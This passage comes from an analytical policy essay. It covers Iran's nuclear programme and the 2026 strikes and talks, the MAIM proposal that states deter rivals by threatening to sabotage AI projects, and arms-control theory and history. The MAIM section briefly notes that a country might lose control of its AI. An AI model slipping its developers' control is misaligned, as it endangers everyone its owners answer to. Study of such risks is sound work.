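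The facilities are only slightly better understood. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran could rebuild in a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. The IAEA also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has in storage, because it has not had access to the workshops since February 2021.

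Even a small number of centrifuges could produce material for a bomb, because turning 60 per cent uranium into one bomb's worth at 90 per cent takes only about 60 separative work units. A hidden plant with 200 modern centrifuges, each doing 5 units a year, would do 1,000 units a year and could finish in about three weeks. No public evidence shows that such a plant exists, but the destruction of 22,000 centrifuges does not rule it out. The strikes may have added years or only months to the time Iran needs for a first bomb, depending largely on whether it can still reach its 60 per cent uranium.

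Iran refuses access to the bombed sites, saying inspections could help its enemies choose new targets. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador arguing that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect. The argument would be convenient for a government with something to hide, and the IAEA replies that no threat suspends Iran's legal duties. But Iran's objection does raise a real difficulty for verification, because the United States sits on the IAEA's board, receives its reports, and has bombed the places they describe.

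Talks have continued through the war without settling the main questions. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reports that by June 2026 they had narrowed to enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of sites and snap inspections. The United States then launched more airstrikes, after Trump warned that Tehran would "pay the price" for the delay, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). A week later the two governments reached an initial deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran had to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

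That deal did not end the dispute. Iran has refused to send the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Washington has been unclear about whether it would accept any enrichment, as Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported in October. On 8 November Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). But within two weeks he was calling the June memorandum a "waste of time", according to a headline in EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile, and mediators could not rule out more fighting (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators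 warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

### Did pressure work, or the agreement?

People who favour pressure credit sanctions with getting Iran to negotiate in 2013 and bombing with destroying its enrichment industry in 2025. The timing supports both claims. Iran made its concessions after its oil income collapsed, and no inspector has seen a working enrichment plant there since June 2025. As far as outsiders know, Iran still has no nuclear weapon.

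Sanctions alone, though, explain little of what Iran did. It added most of its centrifuges while under sanctions. After 2018, American sanctions cut its oil exports more than earlier ones had, and Iran expanded its programme instead of making a new deal. The offer was different in 2013. By then the United States was willing to accept some enrichment in Iran, and Iran could expect sanctions relief if it complied. The earlier demand for no enrichment may have been a mistake. In 2005, before any UN sanctions, Iranian negotiators had proposed a first stage of about 3,000 centrifuges, fewer than the agreement later allowed, and European governments turned them down. However, Iran meant to build many more in later stages, so the proposal was less restrictive than that figure suggests.

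Supporters of the agreement can point to the only period in the table when the stockpile fell and inspectors could confirm it. Breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year, without anyone being killed. The bombing may have lengthened it further, but nobody can measure the result. Supporters also argue that Washington destroyed a working arrangement and so taught other governments that compliance brings no lasting reward. This seems fair in Iran's case, since the United States left while inspectors were reporting compliance, and both bombing campaigns began in the middle of negotiations. The June 2026 memorandum offered waivers that a president could cancel. It is harder to show that governments elsewhere drew the same lesson, because each had its own reasons to keep or give up weapons.

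The American withdrawal only partly explains what Iran did next. Iran is the only treaty member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what its power station needs, and it continued while the Biden administration was trying to revive the agreement. Iranian leaders may have wanted a bargaining chip, the option of a bomb, or both. The agreement also would not have kept breakout time at a year indefinitely. Its ten-year limit on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026, though its limits on uranium would have lasted until 2031.

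On balance, the agreement did more than bombing to produce restraint that others could check, though it probably would not have happened without the oil sanctions. Bombing destroyed more equipment, but it also lost the attackers most of their knowledge of the programme. That makes any later agreement harder to write, because inspectors would first have to establish what Iran still has.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

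Iran was a much weaker target than China would be. It had no nuclear weapons and depended on oil sales, and in 2010 even Russia and China voted for UN sanctions against it. China can retaliate with its own export controls, and no comparable coalition exists against it.

Limits on frontier AI would also do more economic harm than limits on enrichment did. Iran could import fuel for its power station, so limits on enrichment did little harm to its civilian economy. Frontier AI is itself a civilian industry, so a country that agreed to cap it would give up income as well as military power.

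AI is also harder to measure than uranium. Inspectors could weigh uranium to a tenth of a kilogram and work out how long a bomb would take. AI has no agreed equivalent of 90 per cent enrichment. New training methods can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a breakout time calculated from a count of chips could soon be wrong.

Anyone who plans to rely on force should worry that a trained AI model, like Iran's enriched uranium, can be moved before an attack. Iran's 60 per cent uranium stores nearly all the work of thousands of centrifuges in containers that lorries can carry. A trained model similarly stores the work of a huge data centre in files, which, unlike uranium, can also be copied.

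## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

In March 2025 three Americans proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep any country from racing to superintelligence. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

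The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance disrupts the project before it succeeds. It therefore threatens to deny the rival success, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) liken MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

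The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Meanwhile, states would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, avoid fortifying their data centres, and gradually supplement spying with agreed inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone planned for it, and wanted governments to make the resulting standoff more stable. They could be right that states will make these threats but wrong that governments should try to stabilise the standoff.

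Their argument has five steps:

1. A rival that alone had superintelligence would threaten other states' survival.
2. Other states can see it coming.
3. They can disrupt the project.
4. The damage lasts long enough to matter.
5. The target gives way instead of hiding, fortifying its data centres or hitting back.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney groups the steps into three and estimates the probability of each, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold. The inputs are guesses, but they show how an argument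 can be more likely to fail than to succeed even when each step is fairly plausible.

### How much a rival's lead would matter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even be able to destroy their nuclear forces. Other governments could not rely on its promises of good behaviour. The country might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

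Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that any country will get far enough ahead. AI advanced fairly steadily from 2022 to 2025, and they put China only about six months behind the United States. China could probably steal an American model, and nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that a country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, and sometimes that might not work.

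In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. A six-month lead matters little while progress is steady, but it could be decisive if AI did decades of research in that time. This is a good answer to the objection that today's gap is narrow, but it depends on a forecast that a government would have to believe strongly enough to risk a war. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but Chinese AI work is not directed at it the way Silicon Valley's is.

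Hendrycks and Khoja are not worried by this, because intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival or prepare cyberattacks against it. That is true, but a government needs far more conviction to fire missiles at a nuclear power. So fear of a rival's AI will probably lead to milder sabotage long before it leads to strikes.

### Where the red line is, and who can see it

A red line is the point past which a state threatens to act. Hendrycks and Khoja place it at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people.

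But one can turn into the other by small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", in which each step is too small to justify an attack but together they cross the threshold for one. Later events support them. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code, but an observer in Beijing would have found it hard to identify a particular month when China should have objected.

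Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack that caused a national blackout would be unmistakable, even if nobody has said exactly how large a blackout would justify war. Automated research may produce no event that is as easy to recognize. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would not work.

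MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines the problem in more detail. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It gives three reasons why even an earlier line, drawn at the abilities needed for automated research, would be hard to watch:

- A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so no separate project gives the game away.
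- Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do.
- They can go on improving a model after its main training ends.

A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that found China could spy on any of the data centres being built in the United States. Spies who got in might learn how large a project was and what its staff believed about it, but they could not learn anything the staff did not know.

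Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state that needs inspections to detect a violation cannot use the threat of punishing that violation to obtain them. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to the suspected project until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be ordinary blackmail, which governments have good reason to resist.

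It is also unclear how long anyone would have to respond. MIRI cites the view that a recursion could run too fast for outsiders to identify it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If the shorter estimates are right, attackers would have to act before a rival crosses the line, based on a prediction that it will.

### How long sabotage would last

Frontier AI has obvious weak points. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. A few suppliers make the most important parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the study that Perrigo describes, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and warns that American data centres rely on key components made in China.

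Sabotage can damage an AI project more easily than it can stop one. A developer that finds its training run corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even the Stuxnet cyberattack broke only about one in nine of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret, but both sides' AI kept advancing, only more slowly. MIRI admits that the sample of games is small.

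Rapid growth in the supply of chips also shortens the delay an attack causes. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it but doesn't affect new deliveries. If the stock was 1 just before the attack, it is 3ᵗ − 0.9 after *t* years, and returns to 1 in about seven months, when 3ᵗ = 1.9. A project that needed three times the original stock, and would have had it after a year, is delayed by less than three months. So even a raid this destructive might gain less time than governments usually take to negotiate a treaty.

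The calculation assumes that another data centre is available to house the replacement chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that getting enough electricity for a large data centre can take years in parts of the United States, so the real delay could be much longer. An attacker could also cut off the supply of new chips, but the factories that make most advanced chips are in Taiwan, and attacking them would start a far larger war.

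### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second bombing campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and said fire-suppression systems had flooded parts of the sites, causing further damage. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain data centre because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

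The strikes leave little doubt that commercial data centres are vulnerable. The buildings are hard to hide and cannot be moved, and even a state with a weak air force can hit them. Brookings doubts that reinforced walls, jamming and air defences would reliably protect a data centre against repeated swarms of cheap drones.

The Gulf strikes are much weaker evidence that a state could stop a well-defended AI project. Iran was attacking sites that provided cloud computing, and its stated aim in Bahrain was to hurt the American war effort. A frontier developer with saved copies of its model and data centres elsewhere could resume work, though the strikes don't show how soon. Iran also did not have to consider whether the attack would start a war with the United States, because it was already in one. It was firing at nearby countries, whereas China would have to reach data centres thousands of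 miles away on the territory of a nuclear power, whose leaders might respond before knowing whether the incoming warheads were nuclear.

Some frontier projects may move to places where they are easier to threaten. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A threat to attack one of those would be more believable than a threat to attack one in Texas, because the attack would be less likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

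### Whether the target would give way

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised perhaps the most damaging objection to MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as it would if a rival destroyed it, so a threatened state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

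The threat therefore needs to be either almost certain to stop the project or backed by some further harm. MIRI doubts that sabotage can be that effective, so it expects states to resort to threats against things other than AI. That would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

The target can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, strengthen its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff in which neither side knows the other's red lines.

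Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused inspections, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

The point about spending is sound, but the point about intentions is not, because a government has good reason to protect its data centres from a rival that has threatened to sabotage them, whatever it plans to do with its AI. In describing the security dilemma, Jervis warned against treating defensive measures as proof of aggression.

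MIRI and Delaney both recognize that the threat would also need to come with an assurance, because the United States would have no reason to yield if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack might also be willing to limit itself, which would make a joint slowdown possible. Delaney also lists steps for governments that want the standoff to last, such as building data centres far from cities and forgoing the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can monitor their projects. Forgoing that security is a lot to ask, because it would also make the projects easier to steal from.

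### An example: three months from the line

In this invented case, country B's spies report that country A will begin fully automated AI research in three months. B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the report is right.

The rule used earlier for preventive war needs one change, because an attack on an AI project may fail. Let *q* be the probability that A is about to cross the line, *L* what B would lose if A succeeded (set here at 100), and *s* the chance that an attack delays A long enough for B to catch up or reach a deal. Attacking reduces B's expected loss by *q* × *s* × *L*, so it is better than waiting if that is more than *c*, the loss B expects from the attack and its consequences.

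| | Chance of a useful delay (*s*) | B's loss from attacking (*c*) | Loss avoided if *q* is 60% | Loss avoided if *q* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 0.2 | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Missile strike | 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 63 |

**First month.** B privately tells A what it has heard, asks to send inspectors and prepares a cyberattack. It would gain from the cyberattack but not from a missile strike. If A is innocent, it can prove this only by showing B its data centres, which would also show B what to hit. Suppose that an innocent A would let inspectors in half the time, and a guilty A one time in ten. If A refuses, B should raise *q* from 60 per cent to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance that A is innocent.

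In the second month, B launches the cyberattack. A loses two weeks, restores its saved copies and closes the hole that B used. It must then decide whether to stop. Suppose success is worth 100 more to A than a halt by both countries. If A is sure that B will fire missiles, carrying on gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, which is worth 30, so it should stop if the missiles would do more than 30 in harm. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will fire, it should stop only if the harm would be more than 130. A has even less reason to stop if B is not offering to halt its own programme.

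By the third month, B's spies are 90 per cent sure. A strike would avoid a loss of 63 but cause B a loss of 60, so B is just willing to launch one. A can foresee this and has been moving its work to scattered, hidden sites. If that cuts the strike's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5, the loss avoided falls to 45, so B holds back and A crosses the line.

In this version sabotage delays A by two weeks and deters nothing. But if B believes that a rival's superintelligence would be 50 per cent worse, so that *L* is 150, a strike would avoid a loss of 77 as soon as A refuses inspection. B then strikes in the first month, with a 27 per cent chance of starting a war over a false report. The outcome depends on how much B fears superintelligence, which has never existed, and A can only guess at that fear.

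### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI would move MAIM's red line earlier, to something outsiders can count. States would threaten to act against manufacturing advanced chips, or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres, long before anyone automated AI research. MIRI also suggests pairing threats with inducements and credible assurances, such as a share in the benefits of AI.

An earlier line would solve much of the monitoring problem, since a chip factory is easier to find than a change in how researchers work. It would also give everyone more time. But states would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, as MIRI acknowledges.

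A threat to go to war over such a line would also be less credible. As with nuclear programmes, an early attack would gain the most time but rest on the weakest evidence of intent. A government that would hesitate to bomb a laboratory close to building superintelligence would surely hesitate longer over a half-built chip factory. MIRI's version therefore makes more sense as the basis for an agreement than for a threat, because both sides would have accepted the limit in advance.

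### The CNAS study and its headlines

*Superpowers and AGI*, which the think tank CNAS published on 27 August 2026, prompted the year's loudest argument about attacking data centres. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He asks what the United States and China would do if AGI were close or already here, but does not predict when it will arrive.

One of the nine recommendations in the study's summary is to "conduct a scenario exercise" on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Officials would rehearse the decision and find out what they would need to know to make it. Another recommendation is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China about AGI and a better way to track computing power and the other inputs to it.

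The press focused on bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Stokes wanted the United States to prepare for measures up to and including strikes on data centres. Wilkins also quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French trade-press article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes calling one option, evidently military strikes, the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war. Collins (2026) covered the study a week later under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which presented a plan to study intervention as a call for bombing.

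The idea reached Chinese readers in much the same form. The headline of *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the nationalist news site 观察者网, calls the idea utterly reckless and says the think tank proposed attacking Chinese data centres. The article's summary says the idea pushes technological competition towards a shooting war.

This matters for MAIM because its supporters rely on governments to tell each other clearly what they would and would not do. In this case, a private researcher recommended an exercise, and within ten days people had read about air raids in three languages. An official exercise would be harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. It might convince Beijing that American threats were serious, or that it should start moving its data centres underground.

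### The law on force against AI facilities

International law gives little support to a preventive attack on an AI project. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. They may fight in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to peace. The United States, China and Russia can each veto that authorisation, so the Council will not authorise an attack on any of them.

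Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack on it is imminent. The usual test comes from the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. Few governments accept force against a danger that is still developing. After the raid on Osirak, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel for a "clear violation" of the Charter.

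The RAND researchers call threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. That may well happen, but under present law building a powerful technology is not an armed attack, even if its owner could later use it for one. The self-defence claim would be stronger if a state had evidence that a rival was about to use AI to disable the state's nuclear forces, but by then it would probably be too late for sabotage.

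Another legal problem with MAIM is that it consists mainly of threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful.

The law on cyberattacks is less settled. Many governments hold that a cyberattack counts as force if it does the kind of damage a bomb would do, so wrecking a data centre's equipment probably qualifies. Corrupting a training run might not count as force, but it could still be unlawful interference in another country. Governments disagree about how much interference the law allows. No general rule of international law forbids spying in peacetime.

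Even in a lawful war, armed forces may attack a data centre only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, which could be large if hospitals and banks also use the data centre.

A state may respond to another's unlawful act with measures that would otherwise be illegal, as long as they do not involve force. Some cyberattacks might be legal on that basis. But developing frontier AI currently breaks no international rule, and only an agreement to limit AI would change that.

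## When rivals agree to limit weapons

An agreement to limit AI would have to bind governments that treat each other as possible enemies. Such governments have limited their weapons before, though less often than one might expect given how much an arms race costs both sides.

### Common interests between enemies

In 1961 Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which shaped most later thinking on the subject. They treated arms control as part of military strategy, whereas many earlier advocates of disarmament had seen disarmament as an alternative to it. They argued that two enemies both lose from a war neither wants, from spending on weapons that cancel each other out, and from needless destruction if war comes. Each can therefore gain from an agreement without trusting the other any more than before.

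Arms control in this sense doesn't have to mean fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, suggests that the level of armament would not necessarily fall. If two countries can each destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Moving the missiles to submarines makes both countries safer, even if they build more missiles.

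Governments also use arms control to gain an advantage over their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. So the two sides can want different things from an agreement, as long as both prefer it to having none.

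### Inspections that reassure and expose

The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its economic output on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle save much of that money by agreeing to arm less while keeping the same relative strength. The obvious obstacle seems to be fear of cheating, which a country could remove by letting inspectors look wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why so few countries allow such inspections.

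In their model, country B can secretly build a weapon, and country A can respond by attacking or by arming itself. Both would be better off if A rewarded B for not building. B weighs what it could gain by cheating against the reward it could lose. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, *G* what the weapon would be worth to B, *k* the cost of the work, *R* the reward, and τ the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. The model assumes that A always notices a finished weapon. Leaving out the discount for waiting, B keeps the agreement if

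(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × *R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

With λ at 10 per cent, *G* at 60, *k* at 1 and *R* at 10, B expects to gain 5 by cheating. It will not cheat if it has at least an even chance of losing the reward, which requires τ to be at least 44 per cent. If B could build the weapon faster, so that λ was 15 per cent, τ would have to be at least 76 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. When A's spies and satellites already provide that much transparency, the two countries can make a deal without inspectors.

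Inspectors can raise τ, but they also see things unrelated to the agreement. Someone checking a base for banned missiles learns how soldiers guard it and what else is there. The more A learns, the better it would do in a war, and with enough access it would gain more by breaking the agreement and attacking than by keeping it. B can therefore safely allow only so much inspection, a limit Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. If B's limit is a τ of 60 per cent, the two countries can make a deal when the weapon is slow to build but not when it is quick to build, even though a deal would benefit both.

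The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else. Perfect inspection would leave A as well prepared as it would be without an agreement. This assumes there are no false alarms, such as the one American agencies raised over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It obstructed inspectors mostly at presidential palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes but also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Saddam was largely trying to stay alive. The case shows that refusing inspections is weak evidence of cheating, though a government that is cheating can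 also claim that inspections would endanger its leader.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can design inspections that reveal fewer military secrets. The treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss, so verifying a ban required inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and radar. In the second round, they proposed stationing inspectors at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

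Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger, concluding that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would not help an attacker. A country's need for secrecy is therefore partly a political judgement that new leaders can revise. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), summarised by New Books Network, argues more generally that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

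Better technology will not necessarily make inspection easier to accept. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that AI tools can help inspectors find violations in the records they collect, but can also help them infer secrets from the same records.

### Why a longer future can delay a deal

Two countries may also fail to agree when several treaties would suit both, because each holds out for the one it prefers. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this in two stages. First the countries hold out, losing the benefits of a treaty until one gives way. Then each enforces the treaty by threatening to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Earlier theorists argued that this threat works better the more countries care about the future. Fearon agrees, but shows that caring about the future also gives each country more reason to hold out, since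 it puts more weight on the years it will spend under the treaty's terms.

His formula for the average standoff, if neither side gives way at once, is

*d* / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*))

where *d* is the difference in value between the two possible treaties, *r* is the rate at which countries discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each loses every year without a treaty. For example, let each country's preferred treaty be worth 0.75 a year to it and the other treaty 0.25, so that *d* is 0.5, and let each lose 1 a year without a treaty. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the standoff lasts 0.5 / (0.1 × 2.5), or two years, on average.

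If cheating brings 20 a year until the other side detects it and responds, then by Fearon's condition for enforcement, the country with the worse terms will keep the treaty as long as the response comes within ln((20 + 1) / (20 − 0.25)) / 0.1 years, or about seven months. Halving the discount rate to 5 per cent doubles the allowable delay to about 15 months, but it also doubles the average time the countries take to agree on the treaty, to four years.

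The early Cold War fits this pattern. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles expected to get better terms by waiting. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista thinks that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they were likely to get. The evidence does not clearly distinguish between these explanations, and Fearon presents the case as an illustration rather than a full test. Fearon's model also allows only two possible treaties. When countries can propose any compromise, they may settle much sooner.

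Fearon also points out that governments seldom negotiate seriously over limits they cannot check. A study of serious negotiations will therefore make enforcement look like less of a problem than it is.

### Whether high compliance is good news

Countries keep most of the treaties they sign. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes think punishment has little to do with this. In *On Compliance* (1993) and related articles, they argue that breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that a government cannot control. They would deal with a breach by discussing it, offering technical and financial help, and making each country's conduct easier to see. Sanctions are expensive, and in practice only powerful countries can impose them.

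Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good record of compliance may only mean that governments chose treaties that required little of them. They give the example of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She goes to concerts there and in a district that has not cut them, hears no more wrong notes in her own district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

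A deep treaty is one that makes countries depart a long way from what they would otherwise have done. In one model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat of only two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. The largest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37 per cent, and it requires a threat to retaliate for ever.

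The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually demanding, and its signatories often cheated. Coe and Vaynman count it as a success for monitoring without inspectors, because nobody could build a battleship secretly. But Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced. One historian they cite found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Vague treaty wording and a lack of capacity to comply don't explain cases where a country knew its ship was too heavy.

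Chayes and Chayes are probably right about many everyday breaches, and a government that treats every late report as cheating will soon have no treaty. But Downs and colleagues have the better argument where a limit would make a country give up something it badly wants. A limit on AI that changed nobody's plans would be easy to keep but achieve little.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Its inspectors would have wide access, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

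The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order. Countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then work out how to check compliance, and the veto would remain. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

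Each sequence left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Inspectors would also have learned where Soviet industry was, which American war planners knew little about. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its weapons before it could check whether anyone else was building them.

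Dividing the exchange into smaller steps might have reduced these risks. But Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many Americans expected their monopoly to last for years, so there may have been no version that both sides would have accepted.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests for more than four years. Each could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Khrushchev said an American negotiator had indicated that two to four would be enough, but President Kennedy denied this.

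Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley observes that neither came from a technical expert. Kennedy needed a treaty that the Senate would approve, and Khrushchev thought he had already made a concession by allowing any inspections. When Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman promised that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

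The trade-off between transparency and security explains why the Soviet Union wanted so few inspections, but not why the two sides failed to agree on five. Fearon's account of bargaining fits that failure better, although the two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. The treaty needed no inspectors, and if one country resumed testing in the atmosphere, the others would notice and could do the same. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the American and Soviet governments went on to explode hundreds of devices underground and continued to develop new warheads.

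### From SALT to New START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles in 1972. According to Coe and Vaynman, a similar freeze had failed in 1964 because neither country could check from outside whether the other was complying, and satellites had since solved that problem. Fearon notes that by then the hard part was deciding which missiles to count and who would give up what.

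| Agreement | Main limits | Main means of checking | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
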